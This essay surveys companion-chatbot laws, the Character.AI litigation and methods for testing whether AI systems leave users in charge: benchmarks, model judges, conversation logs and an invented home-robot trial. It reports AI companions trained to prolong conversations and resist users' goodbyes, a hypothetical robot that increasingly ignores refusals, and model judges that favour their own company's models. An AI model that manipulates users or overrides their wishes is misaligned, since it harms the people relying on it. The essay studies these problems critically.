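California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that converse like a human, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The law exempts customer-service bots, as well as many game characters and simple voice assistants. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind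 the user every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

An earlier draft would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed this requirement before they passed the bill, so the final law leaves companies free to train companion chatbots to prolong conversations.

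New York's law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, has applied since November 2025. It covers AI companions that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start and every three hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

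Washington State's House Bill 2225, due to take effect in January 2027, addresses how chatbots keep people talking, but only for minors. Its list of manipulative engagement techniques includes simulating loneliness or guilt when a young user wants to leave, and prompting the user to return for emotional support.

European Union law is more general. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social situation. A regulator need not prove that the company meant to distort anyone's behaviour, as long as its system had that effect.

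| Law | Disclosure and crisis response | Limits on prolonging use |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Disclosure if users could be misled; suicide procedure; break reminders for known minors | None |
| New York, Article 47 | Regular notices for all users; suicide procedure | None |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Disclosure; suicide procedure | Bans listed techniques for minors |
| EU, AI Act | Disclosure in a separate article | Bans manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm |

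A single hint at the end of a chat is unlikely to cause what the EU counts as significant harm. The Act's preamble does mention harm that accumulates over time, which might cover a companion that does this every night, but someone would have to show that the hints caused the person to lose sleep or money. The companion laws concern conversation, so a robot that silently follows a person from room to room falls outside California's definition, even if it is rewarded for staying close to her.

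Other American measures mostly resemble New York's. Over two years, lawmakers in nearly every state have introduced bills on chatbot safety, hundreds in all, and Karpas reports that most concentrate on transparency. At the federal level, the GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from offering companions to minors. A month earlier, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement. That inquiry covers the objective itself, but it is a study and does not forbid anything.

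### Character.AI in court

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of the app, died by suicide. She argued that the product was defective and that its messages were harmful. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including claims about the app's design. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the Constitution. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s that November, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle this case and several others.

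The ruling shows that a design claim against a companion app can survive an early attempt to dismiss it, but the ruling does not bind other courts. The parties settled before a jury could decide whether the design caused the death. The case also did not determine whether rewarding long conversations is itself a defect, or what a company owes an adult user.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and liability seems to have been only part of the reason. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* notes that the company had faced multiple lawsuits from families. But in the filing quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company listed its high costs first, alongside "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI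 Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, so an app that holds people's attention can evidently still lose money.

Bankruptcy also makes it harder to resolve anything through lawsuits. It generally pauses private claims, and claimants who win must share the remaining assets with other creditors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". Law360 reported that the company planned to auction its assets, starting from a $20 million bid by Disney. A buyer in such a sale can often take over a product free of most old claims, so deterring the next owner will depend on new claims.

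### Paternalism, free choice and enforcement

Many adults would object to a company or a legislature deciding how long they may talk to a companion app, since nobody limits how long they may read novels. This is a strong objection to a cap on time, but it hardly applies to a rule that apps must respect a user's goodbye. A user who says she is leaving has already chosen to stop, so the app can let her go without judging whether she spent her time well.

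Rules on emotional reliance are easier to criticize as paternalistic. A man with no living relatives may not want another reminder to reach out to people he trusts. A model can suggest it once and drop the subject if he declines, as Draper's panels wanted a care robot to do. Repeating the suggestion would make the conversation worse for him and would not give him anyone to call.

Some adults also want a possessive character, as they might want one in a film. A default that users can change would allow this, provided the character pleads only within the story and the controls for ending a chat or cancelling a subscription stay outside it. Consent hidden in an app's first screen would mean little, and users should be able to withdraw it in the middle of a scene.

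A ban on particular tactics is fairly easy to check, because a regulator can say goodbye to an app a few hundred times and count the replies that use them. De Freitas suggests to Karpas that regulators define which imperceptible tactics are acceptable, since users can't reject what they don't notice. But companies can invent tactics faster than legislators can list them. A ban on engagement objectives would be broader but harder to enforce, because the objective is in training code and companies can rename it. Meta's main reward for its characters comes from annotators' choices, so an inspector who searched the code for minutes or message counts would miss it.

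## Testing whether a system leaves people in charge

A company can rename an engagement objective more easily than it can hide the system's effects on people. Testers can look for these effects in scripted conversations, measurements during use, logs of real conversations, and what people can do after the system is removed. Scripted conversations are quick and cheap but involve no real users. Removing the system can reveal a lasting loss of skill, but only after people have lived with it for months.

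### Scripted tests of chatbots

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 chatbots on six behaviours they think help people shape their own future. In one kind of test, a user asks the chatbot to make an important decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says she will act on the answer. The chatbot scores well if it leaves the decision to her.

For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 possible messages from the researchers' instructions and examples, then scored their quality. The team kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 groups of similar messages and used the most typical message from each group. Each chatbot replied to every message once, with no follow-up. Another model, o3, marked the replies. Each reply starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault. For example, if a student asks for guidance on a statistics problem without being told the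 answer, a chatbot loses 7 points for giving the answer and 4 for asking no guiding questions.

| Behaviour | Average score | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| Asks clarifying questions | 24.2% | GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus (62–81%) |
| Avoids manipulating values | 42.1% | Meta's models (56.2%) |
| Corrects misinformation | 39.6% | xAI's models (50.6%) |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | 39.2% | Anthropic's models (59.5%) |
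| Encourages learning | 33.5% | Claude 4.1 Opus (62.0%) |
| Maintains social boundaries | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 Haiku (93.5%) |

Anthropic's models had the best overall results but the worst on avoiding manipulation of users' values. In those tests, the user has an unusual priority, such as caring more about palindromes than about money, and the chatbot should respect it. xAI's models did well on the four behaviours that mostly fit with following instructions. They did worst on leaving decisions to the user and declining roles such as boyfriend or financial adviser, the two behaviours that most often require a chatbot to resist the user.

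Training a chatbot to follow instructions more closely could therefore raise some scores and lower others, so an average of all six means little. Resisting a user also may not always support her agency. A woman who asks a chatbot to make a decision about her job may have thought about it and chosen to delegate. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some people will prefer assistants with lower scores, and discourage developers from treating the scores as a target.

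Those models date from 2025 or earlier. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, in conversations of up to six turns. A language model plays a user who keeps pressing the model being tested. For example, a learner who can't choose between a design course and a programming course asks the model to pick one, then adds that enrolment is about to close. The model passes if it invites her to weigh the courses by her own interests.

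On agency and purpose, the models showed the behaviour the researchers wanted in 56 per cent of conversations and avoided unwanted behaviour in 44 per cent. The figures for learning were worse, at 46 and 16 per cent. The simulated user had instructions to make the model fail, so these results do not show how often models fail in ordinary use. The pressure also makes the right answer less clear. When the learner asks for a recommendation a third time, a model that only invites her to reflect is starting to ignore what she wants.

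### What counts as a good companion?

Benchmarks for companions differ on what counts as a good reply. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four models with 368 messages based on Reddit users' accounts of their attachment to chatbots. All four encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries, although they rarely presented themselves as better than human company. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users talked about love or friendship, but it set fewer boundaries than OpenAI's o3-mini when users disclosed problems such as loneliness or grief. The ranking of these two models would therefore have depended on which of these topics a test covered.

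In *CompanionBench*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) tested whether 28 models offer more than warmth as companions, using 500 simulated users in English and Chinese. The simulated users reveal more when a reply shows understanding and withdraw when they are judged, lectured or rushed. In one example, a woman is terrified of getting married. She stops confiding after the warmest-sounding reply, which calls her fear normal and tells her how happy she will be. Models specialised for role-play ranked near the bottom, and even the best models were relatively weak at challenging users constructively.

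If an AI companion asks a user what frightens her most, *CompanionBench* could count the question as earning her trust, while *INTIMA* could count it as a way to keep her talking. Both could be right, because people confide in skilled manipulators as well as in good friends.

Liu and colleagues suggest using their scores to train companions. Rewarding disclosure alone could teach a companion to avoid disagreement, because among models of similar overall quality, those that were better at challenging users tended to draw out less disclosure. Every conversation in *CompanionBench* lasts 20 turns, so the benchmark cannot test whether a companion would let the user leave.

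### Can a model judge respect for autonomy?

All these benchmarks use language models as judges, and the evidence that models can apply a marking scheme is fairly good. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people mark 900 of the chatbots' answers, using instructions similar to o3's. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, compared with 0.32 between one person and the average of the others. o3 is therefore a better choice than one crowdworker for predicting how a group of crowdworkers would mark an answer.

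In *ImpactBench*, the majority view of human experts matched the model judge's verdict in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed. With only two possible verdicts, a judge could match them half the time by luck, so the agreement beyond chance is

(0.833 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.67

The experts would still have reversed about one verdict in six. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of conversations, but a consistent bias does not. Liu and colleagues found that judges gave models from their own company 0.21 points more in English and 0.28 more in Chinese. The top three models in English were only 0.06 points apart, so a single judge's bias could easily have changed their order. The team used judges from three companies and corrected for how strict each one was.

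Adding more judges cannot supply information that is missing from the conversation. Two people might both write "just pick one for me", one because she has thought about the choice, considers it trivial and wants to get on with her day, the other because she cares a great deal but has lost confidence in her own judgement. The transcripts are identical, so any judge must give them the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them. A model can fairly judge whether a chatbot accepted a goodbye or carried out an instruction. But whether the chatbot respected someone's autonomy often depends on what that person values, and the person is a better source for that than a model.

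### Questionnaires, timing and steering

Researchers can take measurements from real people as they use robots and other devices. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how robots affect people's autonomy or sense of agency. Most used questionnaires, typically with questions about choice, control or acting as oneself.

Questionnaires can reveal pressure that a record of the robot's movements would not show. In one study, a delivery robot displayed the path it expected an approaching pedestrian to take. Nobody had to follow the path, but people felt less in control when they saw it, and more in control when the robot displayed its own path.

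In many questionnaires, it is unclear what the answers refer to. Someone who agrees that a robot gives her "various options and choices" could mean the buttons on its screen or the jobs it does for her. Some studies relied on a single question.

Five studies used intentional binding, which measures the sense of agency without asking people about it. People tend to perceive the gap between a deliberate action and its result as shorter than it is. In a typical experiment, a person presses a key, hears a tone and estimates the delay. Suppose the real delay is 400 milliseconds. A woman estimates it at 310 when she presses the key herself and at 380 when a motor pushes her finger down, so the binding effect is 70 milliseconds. If the effect shrinks to 20 milliseconds when a robot helps her, she probably feels less responsible for the result.

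Politeness is less likely to distort the results of this method than answers to a questionnaire, but the score can rise even when people gain no control. One of the studies found a stronger sense of agency when a robot met people's gaze than when it looked away. A designer could therefore raise the score by improving a robot's eye contact, even if the robot still often ignored what people told it.

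Nearly all the measures in the review concern the robot's interface or the immediate task. Only two studies, both based on interviews, covered longer-term effects on daily life in any detail. A companion robot that offered its owner ten activities every afternoon could score well for choice even if it left her no time to herself.

The review left out devices that people wear or steer. For these, engineers can record the disagreement angle, which is the angle between the user's command and the device's movement. People notice such interference, as the 24 volunteers in Collier and colleagues' robot-arm study did. But testers can miss the worst of it if they look only at the average angle. Suppose two wheelchairs both average 20 degrees over a minute. The first is always 20 degrees off, which the driver can learn to correct for. The second follows her commands exactly for 53 seconds and moves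 opposite to them for nearly seven, perhaps while she is trying to cross a road. Testers should therefore also report the longest period of strong disagreement, and whether the chair was preventing a collision at the time.

A small angle is also ambiguous. The device may be following the driver, or she may have learned that resisting is useless and started to steer wherever it goes. If she usually changes direction first, she is probably leading. Testers can also ask her before each trip where she wants to go and check whether she gets there.

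### Reading the logs

Logs show what people do when no researcher has set them a task. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One model screened out barely relevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for three risks, and the researchers read summaries of groups of conversations instead of individual conversations. The table gives the rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

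| Risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user forms false beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| The user hands over value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| The user hands over personal decisions or actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Users usually asked for a verdict or a script, and Claude supplied it.

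Rare events are hard to count with an imperfect classifier. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" case rated "severe" would still count as within one level. Suppose 1,000 conversations in 1.3 million are truly severe, and the classifier finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. It will flag about 2,300 conversations, of which about 1,300 are mistakes. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

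The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user returning to say she regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs of regretted or uncharacteristic actions in 0.018 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot. User ratings cannot be used to find the missing cases, because users tended to approve of the risky conversations.

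Training may not remove the problem either. Sharma and colleagues took a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies, and had it choose the best of up to 32 replies to prompts that invited Claude to take over. The replies it chose were about as disempowering as replies picked at random.

The study deliberately does not count every lost skill as disempowerment. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS can still go where she wants. This choice is reasonable, but it means the study would not detect a gradual loss of skills that a person wanted to keep. The study also examined each conversation separately. If someone asks every evening for a year what to cook, each conversation is harmless, and none of them shows that she has stopped deciding for herself.

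Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people to donate their whole chat history. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversation histories that 110 adults donated from Replika and Character.AI, excluding those that were purely role-play. They looked separately for signs of harm and signs of emotional overreliance, such as deferring to the companion on important matters or having difficulty disengaging. At least one sign of overreliance appeared in 63.2 per cent of the histories, but in only 9.8 per cent of the users' messages. Signs of harm appeared in 10.5 per cent of the histories.

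A regulator who treated every sign of overreliance as harm would therefore be wrong most of the time. Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on patterns that recur and reinforce one another. But even donated histories may be too short to show such patterns. Half the donors whose files had usable dates had histories covering about two and a half hours or less. People who agree to share intimate conversations may also differ from those who refuse.

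Most of the relevant logs belong to companies, which decide who can study them. Anthropic has begun to run analyses for outsiders, including researchers at Stanford and Oxford, on about 250,000 Claude conversations each from April and May 2026. The outsiders choose the questions, but Anthropic's lawyers review the plans before the company runs the analysis.

### Taking the system away

Researchers can find out what people are able to do without a system by taking it away, but not from logs of people using it. Several of the studies of learning and companionship already described used such a withdrawal test, including the school trial in Turkey.

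The timing of a withdrawal test affects the result. On the first day, a person may struggle because her routine has changed or she can't remember where she put the kettle. If she recovers within a week, she was out of practice and has lost little. If testers wait three months, she may have relearned everything, and they will miss a dependence that would matter whenever the system broke down. Testing both immediately and after a couple of weeks is best.

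Testers also need a measurement from before the person had the system, which the Japanese study of RoBoHoN lacked. They need a comparison group too, because a woman of 80 may find cooking harder after six months whether or not she has a robot.

Removing the system as a test is pointless or cruel for some people. Taking a feeding robot away from a man who cannot move his arms would only confirm his disability. If a companion calms someone with dementia, she may suffer without it and not understand that it will come back.

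### A test plan for a home companion

The following plan and its numbers are invented. A company wants to sell a robot that chats, gives reminders and helps around the house to people over 70 who live alone and manage most things themselves. It trains the robot with rewards for conversation and prompt help. The company recruits 200 people and randomly gives half of them the robot for six months. The other half get one after the trial. Everyone has the same fall alarm throughout, so nobody loses it when the company removes the robot.

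Before the trial, each person chooses ten everyday tasks that they can do and want to keep doing, such as cooking a meal, planning the week or keeping track of medicines. People choose their own tasks so that the robot isn't penalised for taking over jobs they are glad to give up. An assessor who doesn't know which group each person is in then watches them try all ten.

While people have the robot, the company records four things as well as satisfaction and conversation time:

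- **Refusals honoured.** The robot honours a refusal if it stops and does not repeat the offer that day, except in emergencies that the person has agreed on in advance. The company also counts refusals, because a person who has given up saying no would otherwise look content.
- **Goodbyes accepted.** The robot accepts a goodbye if it replies briefly and then stays quiet until the person speaks or a reminder they requested is due. Testers can check this in the same way as the audit of companion apps.
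- **Time alone.** The company compares the time people asked to have without the robot with the time they got. It records visits and phone calls separately, so that isolation does not count as a success.
- **Tasks done unaided.** People note which of their ten tasks they did without the robot's help that week, and researchers check a sample.

| With the robot | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
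| Satisfaction (out of 10) | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| Conversation per day | 35 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Refusals honoured | 92% | 78% |
| Goodbyes accepted | 88% | 66% |
| Requested time alone received | 90% | 71% |
| Chosen tasks done unaided | 7.9 | 5.2 |

The third, fourth and fifth rows are a reason not to sell the robot, because they show it increasingly overriding what people tell it. A company that looked only at the first two rows would start selling it. The last row is harder to interpret, since people may be letting the robot cook because they enjoy the break, while still being perfectly able to cook.

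To find out, the company removes the robots for two weeks. The assessor tests everyone in both groups on the first day and again at the end. Anyone may have their robot back early, but the assessor tests them first, because otherwise the results would leave out the most dependent people. People who gave up their robot during the six months also stay in the analysis.

| Tasks completed without the robot (out of 10) | Before the trial | First day without it | After two weeks without it |
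|---|---|---|---|
| Companion group | 8.1 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Comparison group, tested on the same dates | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

The companion group regained one task during the two weeks, so part of the first day's drop was temporary. The lasting effect is the change in the companion group minus the change in the comparison group:

(6.6 − 8.1) − (7.8 − 8.0) = −1.3 tasks

If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 tasks in each group of 100, the margin of error is

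1.96 × √(2²/100 + 2²/100) ≈ 0.55

The plausible range is therefore a loss of about 0.7 to 1.9 tasks. Before the trial, the company decided that it would not sell the robot if people lost more than half a task on average. The whole range exceeds that limit, so the company should not sell this version, however much people like it. Setting the limit in advance matters because a company that has just seen satisfaction of 8.4 will be tempted to accept the loss of one task in ten.

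The company can fix the ignored refusals and goodbyes without another trial, because a robot should stop when told to. Addressing the loss of ability requires changing the robot's reward. The robot could receive no reward for unrequested help with the ten chosen tasks, and offer a little less help each time someone manages more. The company should then randomly assign new participants to the old or new way of helping, with the other faults fixed in both versions, and repeat the withdrawal test. This would test the effect of the help directly, which the first trial could not separate from the effect of the long conversations.

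Participants should also see their own results. A man who learns that he can no longer plan his week may want to practise, or he may prefer to leave the planning to the robot. In that case, the robot should help him fully with planning and keep leaving the cooking to him.
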